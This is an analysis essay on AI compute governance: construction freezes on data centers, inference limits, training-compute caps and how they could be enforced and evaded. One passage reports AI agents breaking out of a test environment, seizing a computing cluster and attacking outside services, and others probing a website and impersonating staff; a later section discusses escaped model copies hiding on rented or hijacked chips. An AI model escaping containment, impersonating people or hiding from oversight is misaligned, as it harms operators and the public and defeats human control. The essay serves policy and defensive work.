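It is less clear how much faster AI has improved as a result. As of August, Epoch AI's benchmark results showed no recent speedup, according to IFP. METR's estimate of a doubling in speed at Anthropic suggests otherwise. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results can all be true. Agents that fall short of a good employee can still take over much of the coding and run many more experiments, and a speedup inside one company may take months to appear in other people's benchmarks.

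If AI is already doubling the speed of research at a leading company, slowing the company's AI research agents would gain more time than limiting any other kind of inference. A construction freeze would slow them by limiting both the chips that run the agents and the additional chips they use for experiments, while a training-compute cap alone would limit neither.

### How many agents at once?

A company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents AI chips could soon run. They projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, calculated how many chips that memory would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Working day and night, agents using today's best models would supply as many hours as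 140 million to 700 million employees working 40 hours a week, which means roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure would be about 1.9 billion.

Running more AI agents gives criminals more labor to use and creates more opportunities for mistakes. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during another organization's safety evaluation. Epoch AI says the agents didn't reach any private data.

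A freeze wouldn't have prevented either incident, since the agents ran on chips that were already installed. It would reduce the number of future incidents if incidents become more common as the number of agents grows, but even a drastic freeze would allow a great many agents. If nine-tenths of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate never went into service, the rest could still run 3 million to 17 million frontier agents.

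Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would be dramatically more capable than a few. That is a good reason to be careful about forecasts of automated research, where a thousand agents may all get stuck on the same idea. It is less reassuring about fraud or hacking, where many mediocre agents can do more harm than one excellent one.

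Scarce inference would also help by slowing the spread of new models, and a construction freeze would slow it further. Ord argues that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference to do its best work, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the first day. Its effect on jobs and security would then arrive more gradually, and officials could see what it does before it is widely used.

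### Ordinary use, and safety work

Most inference isn't dangerous. People use it to write software, look things up, translate letters and do their homework. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most of the traffic on commercial AI systems, so ordinary use increasingly means a long series of actions rather than a short chat. An agent that tidies a company's spreadsheets is still harmless in nearly every case. A limit on total inference would affect that agent as much as it would affect one looking for ways into a hospital's network.

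Safety testing also needs inference, and more of it as models improve with longer thinking. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the safety research organization FAR.AI, described this as a growing problem for evaluators. If a model performs better the more someone spends on running it, testers with small budgets will miss abilities that a richer user could find. Independent testers rent their computing power, so a freeze would hurt them before it hurt the companies they test.

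If one model monitors everything another does, the computation needed for monitoring grows with the number of agents, so a freeze that reduced the number of agents would also reduce that need. A shortage of computation would still be a problem if companies monitored less to save money.

If automated research became too dangerous, IFP would prefer that companies move computing and staff from the riskiest research into safety work, defenses against misuse, and serving customers, rather than face a general limit. It calls the proposed ban on data centers possibly "ill-thought-out or even draconian" because the ban would also keep new computing away from those uses. IFP's plan targets the danger much better than a freeze, but somebody would have to define the risky research and check that companies had stopped it.

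### How falling prices erode the limit

Companies can get the same results from less inference every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

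Suppose a freeze leaves the world with half the AI computing it would otherwise have had. A complete worldwide freeze that covered upgrades would take about seven to nine months to do that, at recent rates of growth. The time for cheaper inference to make up the difference is:

**months = 12 × log(2) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)**

With a 13-fold yearly fall, the answer is 3.2 months. Other estimates give longer or shorter times:

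| Yearly fall in the cost of a given result | Months to offset a halving |
|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, soon after a model first reaches a score) | 1.9 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 3.2 |
| 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*, high estimate) | 3.6 |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, low estimate) | 5.2 |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years later) | 5.4 |
| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 7.6 |

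The calculation wrongly assumes that prices fall only because models need less computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, attributes its 5-fold to 10-fold yearly decline to better algorithms, better hardware and competition. Under a freeze, a ban on upgrades would keep out better hardware, and scarce computing would give companies less reason to cut prices. The last row is the fairest guide because it leaves out hardware and competition, but even its rate may be too fast if researchers have fewer chips for finding better algorithms.

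It also assumes that benchmark scores reflect performance on real work. Roodman tested skills with answers that are easy to check, but an agent that runs an office or breaks into a network may not get cheaper at the same rate. The price trend also covers only things that models can already do, so it can't show what a new ability would cost.

Even on these assumptions, a world under a freeze would reach the same amount of AI work about three to eight months later than a world without one, which would have the extra chips as well as the cheaper inference. The delay grows as the freeze continues. Making up for two years of a complete freeze would take another 9 to 11 months at Roodman and Bye's average rate, or 21 to 26 months with better algorithms alone. So a lasting freeze could limit inference quite effectively, but one that ended after a year would hardly be worth the trouble for this purpose.

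A freeze that allowed upgrades would be weaker still. NVIDIA says its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the previous generation, the H200. This is a manufacturer's best case, but a quarter of that gain would still let an operator in New York run five times as many agents in the same building with the same power.

### Which inference would a freeze reach?

Inference for customers would probably shrink first. It already competes for chips with the company's own research, and customers have no say in how the company divides them. A company that expected to automate AI research within two years would have a strong reason to favor its own agents, since falling behind at that point might hurt it more than losing a few quarters' revenue. But AI companies need money, and Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in 2026 suggest that a company short of chips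 first tries to get enough for both uses. In a complete freeze, though, a company could rent more chips only if someone else gave them up.

IFP warns that automated research may widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers the public, giving the company a great deal of economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. If companies did protect their research, a freeze could make this worse, because customers would have less access to AI and fall even further behind. To prevent this, a government would have to tell companies how to divide their chips, for example by reserving a minimum share for customers.

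A freeze would have the least effect on AI agents acting on their own. An escaped copy would need only a few chips, which it could hijack or rent under a false name. Higher rental prices might slow it a little.

### Inference limits in an emergency

Officials may one day have to stop a dangerous model that is already running, which neither a construction freeze nor a training-compute cap would do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restricting inference as a separate power that governments may need, alongside restricting training and post-training. Barnett and his co-authors write that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on inference become the priority and limits on training matter less.

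Their emergency measures begin with finding the machines the model is using, perhaps from its internet address. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance job sites could check that their customers are human, so the model couldn't easily earn money or rent more computers. Shutting down a data center is technically simple, but if copies had spread to personal computers, there might be no way to stop them all. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, or disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, but don't know whether even that would work.

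Once the immediate danger had passed, governments would want to restore safe inference. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Monitors could watch for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could check that chips ran only approved models. If rival governments trusted neither method, they might have to switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Everyone would then lose the benefits of AI until the governments found a better arrangement.

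These controls might have to cover very small clusters. The files for one of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

A training-compute cap would prepare officials for an emergency better than a construction freeze would. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, every cluster of more than 16 H100s would already be in a registered, monitored facility, so officials would know where to find it. They would still need legal authority to shut down a model that had previously been lawful. A construction freeze alone would give them neither that authority nor a list of the chips already running.

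## Could anyone tell whether a construction freeze was being obeyed?

Outsiders could tell whether someone was building a new data center, but usually not whether someone was putting new chips into an existing one. A large site needs land, permits, electricity and cooling equipment, which leave traces long before it starts running, but a chip replacement may leave none. The federal bill forbids both, so enforcing all of it would take inspectors with access to the buildings.

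### What gives a data center away

The earliest sign of a new data center is often a land deal. In California's Imperial County, the developer of a data center of nearly a million square feet needed the supervisors' approval to combine several tracts of land. *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center* (Brennan, 2026) reported that the supervisors approved the plan in April, then backed down in June after months of protest and declared a 45-day freeze.

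Buyers often use holding companies to conceal their identities. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC. But a holding company still has to apply for permits. Almost all data centers have backup diesel generators, which often need an air permit from the state. In a Texas permit database, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. Three people spent most of a summer compiling the first 500 planned sites from sources such as permit databases, investor filings and local news about zoning.

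A developer who wants power from the grid also has to ask a utility for a connection, usually well before the site can open. The utility then knows roughly how large the site will be, though the public may not. Cleanview found no public list of data center connection requests like the lists for new power plants.

Once construction starts, anyone can follow it in satellite images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 show cleared land and new roofs but are too coarse to show cooling fans. The Center for Progressive Reform, a nonprofit, taught community groups to use such images in a February 2026 webinar, *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*. Sharper commercial images show the equipment that distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

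Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt hall that had its cooling units in place but looked uniformly cold in a drone's thermal images, so it wasn't running yet. Epoch AI judged a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia to be operating partly because its spinning fans had left colored smears in a satellite image. But heat doesn't show what the computers are being used for. SatVu (2025), a satellite company, published a detailed thermal image of a busy data center in Texas that belonged to a bitcoin-mining company.

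### How Epoch AI finds a site and estimates its power

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff start with news, company announcements, social media and existing databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for cleared land and for buildings that resemble the company's other data centers. They found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, this way. After locating a site, they look for permits and buy sharper images.

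To estimate a site's power, they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit. Then:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their networks can draw. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI normally estimates the whole site's power capacity by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

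At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the towers' water flow listed in a permit.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that a 200-megawatt site exceeds the federal bill's 20-megawatt threshold, but not to show whether a site that might have 18 or 25 megawatts does. Errors can also be much larger. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because its staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

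### Most chips have a known owner, but fewer have a known address

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to assess how much hidden computing an international agreement might miss. The facilities that Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. But Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips, 78% of the total, to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

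The 15% figure comes from Epoch AI's search, which covered only large sites, mostly ones that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI also estimates that about a fifth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 wasn't in service yet. So the figure doesn't mean that companies were hiding the other 85%.

The 15% figure is also out of date. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing in operation, with a range of 30% to 79%. Part of the increase comes from leaving out chips that aren't running yet, but that alone would raise the figure only to about 19%. Most of the rest probably comes from a longer search and wider coverage abroad.

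The gap does show that knowing who owns a chip isn't the same as knowing where it is. This is less of a problem than it sounds for a freeze in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and federal officials could order all five to list their sites. Smaller owners are harder to trace, and some would have more reason to lie.

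### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They put it at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, for satellite searches. Satellites reliably detect data centers above that size if nobody is trying to conceal them, but may miss smaller ones.

Smaller AI data centers are harder to spot because their cooling equipment is more ordinary. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

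The evidence for the exact figure is thin because it comes from one 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program caught every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, but the largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search, or one using an intelligence agency's equipment, might find smaller sites.

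The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that satellite images may not be enough to find even the largest data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clymer's result, since recognizing a data center in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

Enforcers of a freeze would mostly be looking for changes, which makes their job easier. They could photograph the country on the day the law took effect and compare later images with that first set. A new building would stand out even if its purpose wasn't obvious. It also helps that the bill's hardware rule starts at 20 megawatts, twice the satellite limit. But its use rule has no minimum, so a new 5-megawatt AI site could be illegal and very hard to spot from above.

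The same limit would cause more trouble under a training-compute cap, because inspectors would have to find chips that were already installed when the law began. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If governments lowered the cap to keep up with better algorithms, they would have to look for even smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before chip tracking or monitoring of known facilities does. They can't rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents there.

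### New buildings, old halls

A case in Belgium is a good test of how well outsiders can police construction. In November 2026, the authorities in Wallonia stopped work on a Google data center in Farciennes. Residents had complained of flooding and noise, and Greenpeace had shared satellite images, according to *Belgian authorities halt Google AI data center construction* (Udinmwen, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Greenpeace*, reported that Google had kept building after losing its permit and that a court would hear the case on January 7. Google suspended the work but maintains that it was authorized, according to *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Both sides agree that construction took place.

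Old satellite images would also help where a freeze exempts projects already under way, because developers would have an incentive to exaggerate their progress. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The company building it announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but images showed that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

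Upgrades would be harder to detect, because satellite images don't show racks or chips and a data center's exterior changes little once it is finished. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from the owner and the date, and it uses the site's power to help estimate how many there are. Power alone would be a misleading measure of computing capacity. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts and has 818,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 megawatts and has 1.1 million.

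An upgrade at Google's Omaha site could hide much of its growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents now to 904,000 in late 2028, while its IT power rises from 237 to 395 megawatts. Computing capacity would rise 4.5-fold and power only 1.7-fold. An observer could notice the extra cooling equipment but not the new chips, which would raise the site's computing capacity per megawatt 2.7-fold.

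A change of tenant would be just as hard to see. A cloud company could move its ordinary customers out of a hall and rent it to an AI developer. The bill doesn't forbid the switch itself, but the use rule would then make any further upgrade illegal. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a data center, because the contracts are secret.

Someone could also fill an existing warehouse with racks. A small conversion might look like any other business from outside, and some large data centers are hard to recognize too. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious external fans. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. But the utility would notice a warehouse that suddenly needed 15 megawatts, unless the warehouse generated its own electricity.

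### Power that the grid doesn't record

A data center with its own gas turbines can run without appearing in a utility's records, and could add chips without asking for a bigger grid connection. But turbines are large, noisy and polluting, so they create other evidence.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, but photographs taken from a small plane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. *Georgia agency orders data center’s ‘pop-up’ power plant to halt construction* (Kann, 2026) describes a company that was installing off-grid generators, meant to be a data center's main power supply, without the proper state permits. State environmental officials ordered the company to stop.

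Diesel generators would need regular fuel deliveries. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips would use about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would use twenty. Gas from an existing pipeline is less conspicuous, but the pipeline company would know how much it was delivering.

Another weakness of utility records is that a utility employee who sees a customer using a lot of power around the clock may not know whether it is for AI. Like data centers, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use electricity steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

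### What the Energy Secretary could do

The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, require written answers to questions, inspect data centers and make future permits conditional on compliance.

Inspecting the large sites looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Even if all 1,325 were in the United States, inspectors could cover each one once a year by visiting about 25 a week.

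An inspector could quickly identify the chips in a server, but would also need to know which chips were there when the freeze began. The bill doesn't require an inventory on the first day, and without one, an owner could install new chips in the first few months and claim they were there before the freeze. The Secretary could presumably demand an inventory through written questions and check it against subpoenaed purchase records.

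The Secretary would also have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, heat output, finances, jobs and agreements with utilities and governments. Neighbors could compare these figures with what they saw and heard. The reports wouldn't have to include the number or type of chips or the names of the tenants, though the Secretary could add them.

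The penalties are weaker than the investigative powers. The bill sets no fines, so the main sanction it names is the loss of future permits. That might worry Google, which will want to build again after the freeze, but it would hardly deter a company that expected one illegal upgrade to give it a permanent lead. The government could presumably ask a court to order a halt, but only after discovering the upgrade.

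### What people can police without technical help

Neighbors, utilities and local officials could police much of a freeze on new construction between them:

| Possible violation | Neighbors | Utility | Local officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large data center | Yes | Yes, if it uses the grid | Yes |
| Extension of an existing one | Usually | If it needs more power | Yes |
| Warehouse filled with racks | Only if it is noisy | If the load is large | If it needs permits |
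| Extra turbines or generators | Usually | Not reliably | Yes, with state regulators |
| Faster chips, same power | No | No | No |

Local freezes are especially easy to enforce because many of them are instructions to officials not to approve projects. Los Angeles County's began in September 2026 as a memorandum from the planning director to county staff, according to *LA County Issues Temporary Ban on Data Centers Across Unincorporated Areas* (2026). Anyone can check whether the staff are obeying by looking at which projects they have approved.

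Congress could make a federal freeze easier to police by dropping the ban on upgrades, but operators could then legally fill their existing buildings with faster chips. If Congress kept the ban, it would need to pay for inspectors and require owners to declare their chips on the first day of the freeze.

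## How could a government enforce a training-compute cap at home?

A government could enforce a training-compute cap at home mainly by comparing what developers declare with what cloud companies bill and what auditors find in the logs of jobs run on the chips. Courts and whistleblowers would make falsifying these records risky. No current law requires this comparison, and hardware that could reduce the reliance on company records exists only as prototypes and designs.

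### What developers already have to report

The United States came closest to a federal reporting system under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to the Federal Register (2023), developers had to inform the Department of Commerce about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity. The order also required the department to write rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

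The Defense Production Act lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department used it to send AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and to propose a permanent reporting system that September. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

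The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. His June 2026 order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but participation is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

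States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. These laws concern safety plans and incidents, and a developer can comply with all three without proving how much computation it used.

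The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Even below that level, they must record the computation used for most general-purpose models sold in the EU, and the Commission can ask to see the figure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers.

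A cap would require the government to verify compute totals, which none of these laws does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the former American system all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Developers would have a much stronger reason to falsify those figures under a cap.

### A run five times over the limit

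Suppose a startup rents 5,000 H100s from a cloud company and trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about the same amount. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the run would take:

**5 × 10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days**

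That is about 3.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million to $10 million at the rental prices used earlier.

This run would fall below today's reporting thresholds. It uses half the computation that triggers notification in Europe and a twentieth of the amount in the California and New York laws. Executive Order 14110 would not have covered it either, unless the startup was training on biological sequences. The order covered clusters only if they could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, about 20 times what these chips can do. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, Commerce's proposed rule kept that figure but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It would therefore have covered slightly fewer clusters.

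A government that adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to build most of its enforcement system from scratch. It could use eight layers. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, and the table follows those ratings where they apply:

| Layer | Who reports what to whom | Does it exist today? | What it would show about this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Developers send the regulator a plan before each run and a total afterwards | Yes, for other purposes | The true size, if the startup is honest |
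| Cloud records | Cloud companies report who rented how many chips, and for how long | Billing records, yes; customer checks, soon | More than enough chip-hours to break the limit |
| Chip registry | Makers and owners report each chip's sales and location | Soon | 5,000 H100s at a known address |
| Audits | Auditors read job logs and report to the regulator | Not for compute totals | A month of training |
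| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations to the regulator | Partly | Whatever the records leave out |
| Attestation | Chips produce signed evidence for the regulator | Needs research | Which program ran |
| Partial rerunning | Developers hand over snapshots of the training, and inspectors repeat some of it | Needs research | Training that the startup can't account for |
| Chip licenses | Owners regularly obtain permission for each chip to keep working | Needs research | Nothing by itself, but the regulator could stop the run |

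### The declaration and the cloud bill

If the startup is honest, the regulator needs only the first layer. The startup applies to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator refuses. The application would give the number of parameters and training tokens, so an official could check the total with the usual formula. The startup would have to apply before the run, because a quarterly report, like the one Commerce proposed, could arrive two months after a 29-day run had finished.

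Now suppose the startup declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. A run of that size should take 5,000 H100s about five days, but the cloud company's bill covers 29 days. The regulator can ask what the startup used the chips for during the other 24. The startup may have a good answer, such as failed experiments or serving customers, but it would need records to support it. Faking those records would be a second offense, which may be easier to prove than the first.

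Cloud companies already record the data needed for this check, such as chip type, hours used, network layout and power draw, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at some fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Even at full rated speed, performing 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers takes about 278,000 H100-hours. If the warning came at half that figure, the startup would trigger it on the second day.

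A company that used the same chips to answer customers' questions would also trigger the warning, so the warning is a reason to ask for an explanation, not evidence of a crime. Software can help by classifying the work from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it recognized AI training 95% of the time. But the customers in those tests weren't trying to hide what they were doing, and knowing that a customer is training a model doesn't reveal how large the run is.

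Cloud reporting would also have to cover domestic customers, whom the rules planned under Executive Order 14110 left out. It would not cover companies that own their chips, including the largest developers.

### The registry and the job log

A chip registry would cover those companies. It would record the current owner and address of each advanced chip, from the factory to the scrapyard. This is practical because the industry is concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories making advanced chips in 2023. Owners could lie about an address, but a chip can help confirm its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for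 several years.

In the startup's case, the registry would show that one building held 5,000 H100s. In a year, those chips could do about 60 times as much training as the cap allows for one model, so the regulator would know to audit the building, though it couldn't tell from the registry what the chips were doing. To find unregistered chips, inspectors would use satellite searches and power records, as they would under a construction freeze.

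Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log everything its chips do, including the chip-hours, user, model, and data or code involved, and that auditors check the logs. In the startup's case, auditors could see a month of training, or a series of shorter jobs that each started with the parameters the previous job had produced.

Dean and Larsen designed the system so that companies could show what share of their computing goes to making AI more capable and then agree to reduce it, in one example from 66% to 20%. But a training-compute cap requires the same logs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, requires them because otherwise a company could do forbidden work on computers that nobody is checking.

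Dean and Larsen admit that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the startup could hide the work of 300 chips, which would need about 16 months to perform 5 × 10^24 operations. But 6% of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do the same run in a day and a half.

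An audit good enough for a startup would be far too loose for OpenAI under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The same audit would be much more reassuring under a cap of 10^27, because the hidden 6% would need more than nine months to reach the limit. Regulators who wanted a low cap would also have to check the largest companies in other ways.

### People who know about the run

Engineers have to prepare the data for a large training run, start the run and fix it when machines fail. Any of them might know that the declared compute total was false, and a regulator may learn more from one of them than from a month of power readings.

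California's SB 53 is a useful start but wouldn't protect everyone who might report a violation of a cap. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage severe risks, when they report catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 itself. An engineer who only kept a startup's chips running might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A cap law should protect contractors and cloud company staff as well. It could also reward tipsters, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

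Whistleblowers are least useful when few people know about a violation. AI agents are taking over much of the work of running experiments, so a company may need fewer engineers for a training run, leaving fewer people who could report it.

### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation is evidence, often from the hardware, that a computer ran what its operator says it ran. Nvidia builds some of the necessary parts into the H100. Each chip has secret keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine when it starts, and can produce a signed report. Cloud customers use this to confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine they rent.

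A regulator would need a signed statement about a whole training run, which is much harder to produce. The startup's run used 5,000 chips, and Ansari reports that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips didn't yet work across many of them at once, though this rests on older sources and Nvidia had promised wider support. H100s also have counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari therefore considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against dishonest ones. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

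Sensors outside the chip may be ready sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a model or training one. Software that had learned the current patterns of permitted work, defined as everything except training, flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

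This is an impressive result for a cheap sensor, but the monitor only detects work that differs from what was permitted, and enforcing a cap also requires measuring how much training has been done. If the startup had promised to do no training at all, the monitor would catch it almost at once. If the startup had permission for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the current would look much the same on day 5 as on day 6, when the training became illegal. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. With a separate sensor on each of 5,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 13,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals before acting on them. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work.

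Reinforcement learning and training spread over many sites both weaken some of these technical checks.

### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors could also check a declared run by repeating a small part of it. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that software built into the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters during training and record its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if the snapshot does. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the matching snapshot and the training code and data that led to it. The inspectors would then repeat the training from one snapshot to the next and check whether they got the same result.

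The startup would be in trouble quickly. It declared only 18% of its training, so a fingerprint chosen at random has an 82% chance of coming from the part it left out. With just three fingerprints, the chance that at least one belongs to undeclared training is:

**1 − 0.18³ = 99.4%**

Rerunning is also cheap. Repeating 1% of the declared training would take about 6,000 H100-hours, or less than $20,000 at the same rental prices.

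These figures assume that the fingerprints are genuine and spread evenly over the month. The software to record them doesn't exist yet, and Ansari notes that nobody has a provably secure version of the method. Proofs that would reveal nothing about the model need far too much computation for a large run. Shavit suggested doing the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Engineers have begun to build related systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of them in TIME in August. Amodo, one of the firms involved, describes its work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, in which network taps copy the data passing between machines so that a checker can recompute some of the results. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of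 H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

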